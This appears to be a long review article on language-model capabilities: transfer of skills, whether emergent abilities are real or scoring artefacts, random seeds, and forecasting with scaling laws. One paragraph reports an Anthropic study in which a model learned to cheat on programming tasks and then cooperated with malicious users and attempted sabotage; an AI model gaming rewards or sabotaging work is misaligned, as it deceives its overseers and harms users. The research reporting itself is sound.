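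In a follow-up, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), Zhao, Kaur and colleagues fine-tuned models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on good texts that combined two or three skills. The models also became better at combining four or five, and at combining skills left out of the fine-tuning. They had apparently learned something about combining skills in general. Unlike the Othello and clock experiments, these tests involve models that people actually use, but they show only behaviour, and nobody has traced the mechanism inside the models.

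### Does practice at mathematics and code carry over?

Reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming rewards habits such as breaking a problem into steps and checking the result. Developers hope these habits will help with other work.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 20 open models that had received extra training in reasoning, and found that most of those that got better at mathematics had gained little elsewhere. The researchers then trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone in two ways. With reinforcement learning, the improvement spread to other fields, but fine-tuning the model to imitate written solutions often made it lose general skills. Reinforcement learning changed the model's internal workings much less, which may be why it did less damage.

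How far the benefit spreads depends on the subject. Cheng, Hao and colleagues compared six kinds of task in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025). Models got better at mathematics, programming and science when they practised on other subjects, but improved at logic puzzles, simulation and work with tables mainly by practising on those tasks. The first three subjects are common in pre-training data, so practice on other subjects may have helped the models use what they already knew.

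Yue, Chen and colleagues argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model choose a good approach more reliably, and that the ability was there before. They used the measure OpenAI had used for Codex, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. The trained models did better when k was small, but with many attempts the original models caught up and often solved more problems.

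Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia disagreed the same year in *ProRL*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model never solved in any number of attempts. The two results are compatible if short training brings out existing skills and long training adds new ones. The distinction may matter little to users, since a skill that appears once in a thousand attempts is useless to most people until training makes it reliable.

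Training for one task can also produce unwanted behavior in others. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real programming tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. To their surprise, it also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage in other settings, though neither had been rewarded. This is a change in what the model tends to do more than in what it can do, but it shows that training on code can affect behavior unrelated to code.

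The evidence from leading models in 2026 is less controlled. Claude Opus 5 improved at computer security even though Anthropic had avoided training it on that subject, which suggests some transfer. But outsiders can rarely distinguish transfer from direct training without knowing what a model was trained on.

### Law of gravity or bag of tricks?

A model can predict data well yet learn little about what produces it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) showed this with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They simulated millions of solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would go next. It predicted almost perfectly, even for solar systems it had not seen.

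The researchers then fine-tuned the model to give the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The model's answers implied a different formula for each of five sets of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not include distance. A comparison system that was directly given the masses, positions and velocities recovered the right law every time.

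The test may be somewhat harsh. A planet's own mass affects the force but has almost no effect on its path, so learning it would have done little to improve the model's predictions. But the result fits what the same researchers found in Othello. When they fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often made mistakes, though the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the right one. The model had recovered "enough of" the board to predict next moves, but it could not reliably reconstruct the whole board.

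*Large Language Models and Emergence* builds a broader objection on findings like these by distinguishing emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A pocket calculator is highly capable, with efficient methods for many kinds of arithmetic, but it cannot identify similarities between those methods or adapt one to a new purpose. The paper describes intelligence as doing "more with less" by applying a few compact ideas across different fields, as people have done with the inverse square law for gravity, electric charge, sound and light. It argues that language models have shown at best a growing collection of separate capabilities, some of which rely on memorised examples or on shortcuts that fail in unfamiliar cases.

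Havlík, by contrast, argues that an ability such as recognising cats belongs to a network as a whole and not to any single part, much as other complex systems in nature have properties that their components lack. He considers this enough to make the ability genuinely emergent. *Large Language Models and Emergence* also requires a simple internal description that accounts for the behaviour without going through every weight.

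The clock-arithmetic model meets that stricter test, since a few waves explain its answers. Othello-GPT meets it in part. The paper finds only weak evidence that the internal board causes the model's moves. That assessment undervalues the editing experiments, but the many local rules are a fair reason to doubt that the model's knowledge is compact. Nobody knows enough about the inner workings of the largest models to say whether they meet the test. The objection concerns how efficiently a system reaches its results, so even capabilities far beyond a person's would not settle the question.

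Developers may not need to know whether a model has learned a general method or a collection of shortcuts to find out what it can do, since a model with enough shortcuts can still write software or break into it. The distinction matters more for predicting where an ability will stop. A general method for adding on a clock works for every pair of numbers, while a set of local rules can fail in any case the rules don't cover.

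## Do capabilities appear suddenly, or do the tests make it look so?

The network that learned clock arithmetic built up its method gradually, but its test scores rose suddenly. Since 2022, researchers have debated whether language models really gain abilities suddenly as they get larger, or only appear to because of how people score the tests.

### The 2022 claim

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of scores against model size, such an ability shows up as a flat line at the level of guessing, then a steep rise. They collected dozens of examples from published results, many of them from BIG-Bench, a set of more than 200 tests that 450 researchers compiled. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, points to a list of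 137. Three of the best known are:

| Task | Model family | Parameters when scores left chance level | Training computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, including history and law. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word means the same thing in two sentences.

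Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, and that larger models might well have more of them. The size needed for an ability varied between models, and they did not claim it was fixed. Google's LaMDA began to succeed at arithmetic only at 68 billion parameters, about five times the size at which GPT-3 did. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat random guessing, while GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Better training data may explain this, since PaLM was trained on more code and more languages than LaMDA.

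The threshold also depends on what counts as having an ability. *Large Language Models and Emergence* gives GPT-3's accuracy at three-digit addition as 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. Wei and colleagues put the threshold at 13 billion because 8% is better than chance, but few users would say that a model with 8% accuracy can add three-digit numbers.

### When every token has to be right

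The 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford University, argued instead that the models had improved smoothly and that all-or-nothing scoring made the improvement look sudden.

Suppose that an answer is five tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it earns the point with probability p⁵. A gentler score could count the wrong tokens instead, which average 5(1 − p):

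| p for each token | Whole answer right (p⁵) | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0003 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.2 to 0.5 removes one and a half errors from the average answer, and so does raising it from 0.5 to 0.8. But the first improvement barely changes the all-or-nothing score, while the second raises it from 3% to 33%.

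To connect this with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that the loss on each token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, following a simple scaling law, (N/c)^α, in which c and α are constants and α is negative. The probability of a right token is then exp(−(N/c)^α), and for an answer of k tokens

accuracy(N) ≈ exp(−(N/c)^α)^k

This formula changes smoothly. But these graphs usually multiply the model's size by ten at each step along the horizontal axis, which makes the curve stay near zero and then climb steeply. Longer answers make the climb look more abrupt. The researchers acknowledge that errors are not really independent, but their curves look much like the published ones.

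A short test makes the effect worse. If a model's chance of getting each token right, p, is 0.3, it gets a five-token answer right about once in 400 attempts. On a test of 100 questions, it has a 78% chance of scoring zero, which would make it look completely unable to do the task.

GPT-3's results on three-digit addition roughly fit this account. If a right answer needs three right digits, the three models' accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% per digit, which is a much steadier climb. The largest model also has 13 times as many parameters as the middle one, which has only about twice as many as the smallest, so even steady progress would put most of the gain in the last step. This check is rough because GPT-3 does not process numbers one digit at a time.

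### Three tests of the mirage

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using four models from the GPT-3 family with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. When they counted only exact answers as correct, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, the improvement looked smooth. With more test problems, even the smallest model gave exact answers more often than chance. But they tested no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so their results can't establish how smooth the change was in that range.

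Their second test used BIG-Bench, which has 39 main metrics for scoring tasks. If the jumps came from the models, they should appear under any reasonable metric. Schaeffer and colleagues found possible jumps under at most five of the 39. Of the jumps that Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92% occurred under two metrics, exact match and one that gave a point for a multiple-choice question only if the model gave the right option the highest probability. This percentage would be more informative if we also knew how many of the tasks use those two metrics.

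They then rescored multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's performance had seemed to jump, using the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth. The jumps disappeared. The researchers also warn that a search through so many combinations of task, score and model family will turn up some jumps by chance. They count about a million combinations, but their figures (220 tasks, 40 scores and 10 families) multiply to 88,000.

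For the third test, the researchers tried to create false jumps in image models, where they knew of no reported jumps. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when the researchers counted only pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to rebuild pictures seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving a point only when a network recognised every character in a set. These experiments prove that the choice of score can make smooth improvement look like a jump, but not that it caused any particular jump reported in a language model.

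Schaeffer made a stronger claim in public than in his paper. He told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that the mirage exists only "because of the programmers' choice of metric". In the paper, he and his co-authors conclude that some of the claimed abilities appear to be mirages, and they say that language models may still have emergent abilities. They could not test several of the models in the 2022 paper, including PaLM, because those models were private.

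Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, loss improved in small models even while the usual scores stayed near chance. They thought this was an incomplete explanation of the sudden gains, because it did not explain why the scores eventually rose or at what model size.

### Is 37 nearly right?

Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* defends partial credit with the example of 100 + 278, where 376 is wrong but much closer to the correct answer than −9.34. Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that giving a model some credit for 37 is of little help in judging whether it can add.

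Giving partial credit and counting only exact answers are both reasonable ways to score a model. Partial credit can show that a model is getting closer to an ability, while an exact score better indicates whether people can use that ability. For a customer who needs correct sums, a rise in accuracy from 8% to 80% is a large change even if the model's error rate on each token fell smoothly.

When a problem takes many steps, gradual improvement at each step can produce a sudden jump in the success rate. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak's blog Windows on Theory, compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases gradually with practice, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Similarly, suppose a problem takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins the answer.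 A model that gets 95% of steps right will solve it 0.6% of the time, one that gets 99% right will solve it 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right will solve it 90% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues used the same arithmetic to explain the jumps away, but here the jump in the final score is what matters to the user.

### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Some jumps remain even when researchers give partial credit. In one BIG-Bench task, a model converts text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, which records how words sound. Wei showed that the loss on this task, though a smooth measure, still bends sharply at a certain model size. He also rescored some tasks with other BIG-Bench measures that give partial credit, and the improvement was still steep. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that jumps can occur even in single-step predictions, where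 there is no long answer to penalise.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides the most thorough evidence of this kind. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared their scores on 12 tests with their pre-training loss instead of their size. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. This helps explain why LLaMA-13B, a later model trained on more text, could beat GPT-3 at MMLU with less than a tenth as many parameters.

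On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. These four were MMLU, a Chinese equivalent called C-Eval, the math word problems of GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Du and colleagues therefore propose a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

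They checked whether the thresholds came from the scoring by looking at the probability that the models gave to the right option on MMLU and C-Eval. This also stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score did improve before then, but Du and colleagues argue that the improvement meant nothing. For a question with four options, the score is

B = Σⱼ (yⱼ − qⱼ)²

where qⱼ is the probability the model gives to option j, and yⱼ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. A model that is always certain of option A averages 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, only half as much, although neither has used the question at all. A model can therefore improve its Brier score a great deal just by becoming less sure of itself.

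A reanalysis by Du and colleagues weakens the LaMDA result. They examined the four tasks for which Schaeffer and colleagues had published Brier scores, and concluded that only the largest model did better than chance on any of them. The improvement was smooth, but most of it occurred while scores were still no better than chance. Their argument relies on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues adjusted the scores for the number of options, so it is plausible but not conclusive.

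The thresholds that Du and colleagues found mark the start of a gradual climb in scores, not a sudden jump. The climb began once the loss fell below 2.2, but that figure doesn't apply to other developers' models, because loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides it into tokens. Du and colleagues also tried the smoother scores only on the two exams, not on the math problems.

More recent studies have looked for sharp changes without using all-or-nothing test scores. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of such scores, but reports discontinuous changes in continuous measures taken inside small models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) finds that the probability of the correct token can also rise sharply, both during training and from one model size to the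 next. In the same study, altering a few attention heads in models that did not yet have a certain ability made the ability appear early. A model may therefore lack only a small part of what it needs for a task it still fails completely.

Abilities may arrive abruptly even though the overall loss falls smoothly. One explanation is that the loss averages over a huge number of small skills. If a model learns ten thousand of them, each suddenly but at a different time, no single one visibly changes the average.

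### The luck of the starting point

In nearly all these graphs, each point usually represents a single training run, a weakness that neither side had emphasized. A model's starting weights and the order of its training data are random, and both depend on a number called the seed. Training a large model is so expensive that researchers rarely repeat it with another seed to check whether they get the same result.

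In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used models small enough to train hundreds of times. In one experiment, they trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some models had learned a method that worked on the longer numbers and others had not, with few in between, even though models of the same size differed only in their random seed.

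As the models grew, the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success, but the share of models that reached at least 20% accuracy rose gradually. Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 20% at one size, 40% at the next and 60% at the one after. A researcher who trains one model of each size might see two failures and then a success, and conclude that the skill needs the largest size. With other random seeds, the skill could have appeared earlier or not at all. In a similar experiment on counting, Zhao and colleagues found that some seeds gave a sudden jump across model sizes and others gave a nearly straight line.

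The researchers did find a real minimum model size for addition. Models with a single layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were, and successful runs appeared quite suddenly once models had three layers. That minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a graph with one run for each size could easily have made it look larger than it was.

Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with the model's loss on the worst token of each answer, a measure that changes smoothly. The two groups still appeared, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created them.

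The split was even clearer in a grammar task. The researchers trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two different rules. For the sentence "The bird that can sing does fly," the correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb and gives "Does the bird that can sing fly?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Can the bird that sing does fly?" Of 80 models with six layers, most followed the correct rule every time on new sentences, but some never did. Models with three layers mostly scored about 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently.

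Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train a large language model from scratch 80 times, so they took the 500-million-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model, and replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random numbers. They then trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, using 80 different seeds. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the models scored close to zero. At a share of 10%, the models split into two groups, one still near zero and the other scoring 25% or more. When the share was above 20%, all of them scored roughly 25% or better. A 1.5-billion-parameter version reached that level consistently at a share of only 10%.

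Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the split was mainly between models that had learned to answer with one of the four letters and models that had not. The result is much weaker evidence about how models gain knowledge or learn to reason. The experiment also re-randomised only the top of a model that had already finished pre-training. Still, it shows that chance can determine whether a real language model has a simple skill at all. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how different those companies' models would be if retrained with another seed.

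### Sharp, predictable, intended

People who argue about emergent abilities are often answering different questions: whether the change is sharp, whether anyone could have predicted it, and whether anyone intended it.

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that all-or-nothing scores and short tests can produce jumps in measured ability, and that this accounts well for GPT-3's arithmetic. Their critics have shown that it does not account for every case. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, adds that a steep curve may be smooth in any real model and become a true break only in the mathematical limit. Even a true break would not prove that the model had formed a new mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, notes that an ability may also appear suddenly while the mechanism behind it develops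 gradually, as in the clock-arithmetic network.

A sudden change can be predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature. A smooth change helps with prediction only if somebody is measuring the right thing beforehand. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the Stanford researchers, told Quanta that the transition is "much more predictable than people give it credit for". Tianshi Li of Northeastern University objected that the Stanford paper does not explain which scores will suddenly improve, or when. Schaeffer and colleagues had explained jumps that had already happened. In his 2023 reply, Wei wrote that he had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could use a smooth measure to predict exact scores, and that some abilities were unpredictable even from a model trained with half the computation.

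Experts can misread a flat line, as GPT-3's developers did with the Word in Context test. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suspected the model's basic design or training goal. They suggested training a model of similar size that could use the words on both sides of a gap. PaLM later succeeded with essentially the same design as GPT-3 but three times as many parameters. Once one model has crossed a threshold of the kind Du and colleagues found, developers can estimate when others trained on the same data will cross it, but they cannot tell from the flat part of the curve where the rise will begin. Barak's objection applies even when the loss is perfectly predictable, because people often do not know which smaller skills a new task requires until a model has solved it. If luck matters as much in large models as in small ones, then for some abilities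 developers could at best forecast the probability that a model will have them.

The scoring dispute does not affect whether anyone intended an ability. Wei and colleagues noted that the tasks in their examples were not explicitly part of pre-training, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not dispute this. OpenAI did not design GPT-3 to add, whether its addition improved gradually or all at once.

Havlík counts an ability as emergent because it belongs to the whole network, so he considers arguments about scores and loss thresholds irrelevant. Emergence need not be abrupt in physics either. The pressure of a gas, a standard example of emergence, rises smoothly as someone pumps in more gas.

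## How well can developers predict what the next model will do?

Large training runs are expensive, so developers try to predict their results from smaller models. They can forecast the loss well, but particular skills are much harder to predict, and these matter more to users and regulators.

### The formula behind the forecasts

The main tool is a scaling law, a formula that developers fit to the losses of small, cheap models and then extend to a large one:

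L(C) = aC^(−b) + c

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, and L(C) is the model's loss at the end of training. The loss cannot fall below the constant c, however much computation is used, because text is never completely predictable. The gap between the loss and c equals a when C = 1. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies that gap by 10^(−b), so the gap shrinks faster when b is larger.

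Suppose a developer trains three small models with 1, 10 and 100 units of computation, and they reach losses of 3.20, 2.90 and 2.66. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.30 and the second by 0.24, which is 80% as much. So 10^(−b) is 0.8, and b is about 0.097. The first drop of 0.30 was 20% of the original gap, so a is 1.50 and c is 1.70. The developer can now forecast a model with 10,000 times as much computation as the largest of the three:

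| Computation (units) | Gap above the floor | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 3.20 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 2.90 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 2.66 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 0.39 | 2.09 |

A loss of 2.09 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 12%, compared with 7% for the best of the small models. Nobody can tell from the loss whether the model will be able to translate French or break into a web browser.

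The forecast is also sensitive to small measurement errors. If the third model's loss had been 2.67, the same steps would give 2.18 for the large model, so an error of 0.01 in one measurement would change the forecast by more than 0.08. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, warn that extrapolation compounds small errors in this way. They looked for a scaling law in models with as few as 4 million parameters, trying different training settings for each size. They found no reliable law with 4 or 16 combinations of settings, and got an accurate one only with 256. Small models are very sensitive to their settings, and a badly tuned one has a higher loss than a well-tuned one of the same size.

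Mistakes in fitting scaling laws have misled developers. Lourie and colleagues recount that the two most influential studies of these laws contradicted each other. The first, in 2020, advised developers with more computation to increase a model's size much faster than its training data. The second, in 2022, found that the two should grow at the same rate. Developers who followed the earlier advice trained their models on too little text.

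Most companies keep their forecasts private until they have the result, but Marin, an open project for training language models, published one before launching a run. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team forecast a loss of 2.252 for a 129-billion-parameter model. The actual loss was slightly lower, so the forecast was a little off, but outsiders could check it.

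### GPT-4's scores, predicted from small models

The best-known forecasts of this kind appear in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It used this law to predict GPT-4's final loss on its own code, which it had excluded from the training data. OpenAI describes the prediction as highly accurate but published neither the constants nor the size of the error.

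OpenAI also forecast a skill. It used HumanEval, the set of 164 hand-written programming problems on which it had tested Codex, and fitted a similar formula:

−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of attempts in which a model solves a problem, and α and k are positive constants. The logarithm makes progress visible while a model still fails almost every time, because a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%.

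OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of how well it would do on each group, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI reports that the prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate and that the others were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

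The team recorded its predictions in advance, which makes them better evidence than a curve drawn through known results. But the method works only on problems that every model in the comparison solves at least once, given enough attempts. It therefore forecasts how reliable a model will become at something that smaller models can already do occasionally. It could not be used on the hardest problems, where a new skill was most likely to appear.

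On another task, the trend among smaller models would have led to the wrong prediction. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) presents tasks on which larger models do worse, including one called Hindsight Neglect. A typical question describes someone who accepts a bet with a 90% chance of losing $50 and a 10% chance of winning $5, and who wins. The model has to say whether accepting the bet was a good decision. It was a bad one, but larger models were more likely to be misled by the win. GPT-4, however, got nearly every question right. OpenAI gives this as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict.

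### Smooth loss, uncertain skills

A year earlier, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic had pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that a model's overall loss improves predictably but its specific skills do not. They compare the loss, which averages over many skills, to a season's average weather, which is easier to predict than the temperature on a given day.

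Their examples include GPT-3's three-digit addition and the MMLU exam. Versions of Gopher, a DeepMind model, with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, little better than guessing, while the full model with 280 billion scored 60%. The full model is more than 45 times as large, so we can't tell from this comparison alone how abrupt the change was. The step was much smaller in their third example, where Google roughly doubled a model from 68 to 138 billion parameters. The share of its programs that solved the given problem rose from 6% to 13%, after very little progress over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

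Ganguli and colleagues argue that the combination of predictable overall performance and unpredictable new skills encourages companies to build models whose effects they cannot foresee. The scaling law makes the investment less risky, since a company can calculate the cost of a larger model and be fairly sure that it will be better overall.

Even after building a model, a company may not know everything it can do, because people can ask it about anything. To illustrate this, researchers had language models predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. They chose the task partly because they believe nobody should use language models for it, and they wanted to show how a harmful ability can develop unnoticed.

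### Where multiple-choice scores go astray

Even on a familiar test, scores can be harder to predict than the loss. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined this for multiple-choice exams, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. They followed individual questions through each stage of scoring and measured how closely the result tracked the computation used in training.

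Scoring starts with the probability that a model gives to the right answer, out of everything it might write. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, this probability correlated with training computation at above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The scorer then considers only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. After this step, only about 40% of the questions still had a correlation that high. The correlation weakened further when the scorer marked each answer right or wrong.

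A model's answers to multiple-choice questions are hard to predict because they depend on the probability it gives each wrong option as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right option out of four a probability of 0.4. If the other three get 0.2 each, the model picks the right one. If a single wrong option gets the remaining 0.6, the model picks that instead. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by many orders of magnitude.

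These variations do not cancel out over a whole exam. The smoother Brier score, which featured in the dispute over sudden jumps, did not restore predictability, because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. This explanation does not cover tests in which a model writes a program or works out its own answer. The study also used fairly small models, with at most 13 billion parameters.

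### Getting small models to show a skill early

When every existing model scores at chance on a task, developers have no trend to extend. One way around this is to fine-tune small models on the task, as Snell, Wallace and colleagues did in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). A fine-tuned model starts to beat chance at a higher loss, and so at an earlier stage, than a model given only a few examples in its prompt. With more fine-tuning data, this happens even earlier.

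The researchers described the effect with a formula for E, the loss at which models begin to beat chance after fine-tuning on D examples:

E(D) = k(log D)^α + m

The researchers estimated the constants k, α and m from models fine-tuned on different amounts of data. They then set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt to get a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

They fitted this to partly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 of the loss at which the skill appeared. On MMLU, forecasts succeeded up to 4.3 times the computation of the models used for fitting. The limit was 3.9 times on the math problems of GSM8K, 2.3 times on a test of grammar, and 1.9 times on a test of common sense.

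Even the longest of these ranges would not have covered the step from GPT-3 to PaLM, which used about eight times as much computation. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's programming ability across a thousandfold increase in computation, but its task was easier because it started from models that already solved some of the problems. Snell and colleagues also tried their method on APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which Meta's largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.16%. They predicted that the skill would appear at about 325 billion parameters, but could not check this because there was no LLaMA 2 model of that size.

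Two years later, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) made much more progress in *Hinted Scaling Laws* by giving small models part of the solution. They tested three kinds of help: showing the model the beginning of a worked solution, showing it the whole solution with some words hidden, and having a stronger model influence the choice of each token. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that scored close to zero without any.

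More help also had much the same effect as more training. Suppose that seeing half the solution helps as much as a hundredfold increase in computation. A small model's score with half the solution then shows roughly what a model with a hundred times the computation will score without help. The researchers fitted one curve to both:

accuracy = σ(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃)

Here H is the amount of help, the three β values are constants, and σ is the S-shaped curve used in the theory of testing. The full version also has an adjustable floor and ceiling. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for a model working alone.

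They tested this on Delphi, a series of open models from Marin built to a single recipe at different scales. Using models trained with at most a thousandth of the largest model's computation, they forecast the largest model's GSM8K score of 25.9% to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three benchmarks, their method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

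Ordinary forecasts can also be far too high. When the researchers fitted the usual curve to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would score nearly 100% on a set of competition mathematics problems. It scored 12%. With hints, the forecast from the same two models was off by 3 percentage points.

Random variation between training runs also makes these forecasts less accurate. The mean error on Delphi was 10.2 points when the researchers used one run at each scale, and 3.3 points when they averaged several runs with different random seeds at most scales.

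Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast the scores of models that already existed, so their method has not yet been shown to work on a future one. It also needs a correct worked solution for every problem. Exams can meet this requirement, but the researchers expect such solutions to become harder to obtain as models improve. There are no solutions to give as hints for a skill that nobody has imagined.

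### Learning from other people's models

Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, showed how to forecast model performance without training any models. The method reduces test results from about 100 public models to a few underlying abilities. Families of models differ in how efficiently they turn computation into those abilities, but the abilities relate to more complex skills in much the same way across families. Ruan used simpler tests to predict accurately how well models such as GPT-4 performed as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps. GPT-4 had been on the market for a year by then, so this was a test of the method rather than a forecast of an unknown result.

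The relation between computation and skill can also change after pre-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) examines the best scores that post-trained models reach for a given amount of pre-training computation. These scores have been mostly stable over time, except in mathematics. Developers have applied reinforcement learning especially heavily to mathematics, which probably explains the exception. An older curve would have given good predictions for most subjects but not for mathematics, where AI has produced some of its biggest surprises.

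Other researchers use a neural network instead of looking for a single formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) presents one that learned from the training records of public models. It predicts a model's later scores from its scores so far and its losses on individual tokens. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curves. The error on a task that developers care about could still be much larger than the average.

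In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed published data and found that test results closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. Developers who publish one successful forecast may therefore have chosen a task whose results happen to follow a simple trend.

### How human forecasters have done

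Companies publish few of their own predictions, so the best long-term record comes from forecasting contests. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, organised one in which professional forecasters predicted the best AI scores on several benchmarks for June 2022 and the three years after. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, on which the best model at the time scored about 7%.

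The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and about 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt had expected slower progress than they did. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reports that Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in June 2022, almost three years earlier than the forecasters expected. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, predicting about 57% when the best model reached 67.5%. On a third benchmark, which measures whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately altered pictures, progress was slower than they expected.

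New methods explain much of the forecasters' error on the MATH benchmark. Minerva was a version of PaLM with extra training on mathematical text. It wrote out its reasoning, as in chain-of-thought prompting, and chose the most common answer from many attempts. Chain-of-thought prompting and PaLM both appeared after the forecasters made their predictions. A forecast based only on the trend from larger models would have missed the effect of combining these methods.

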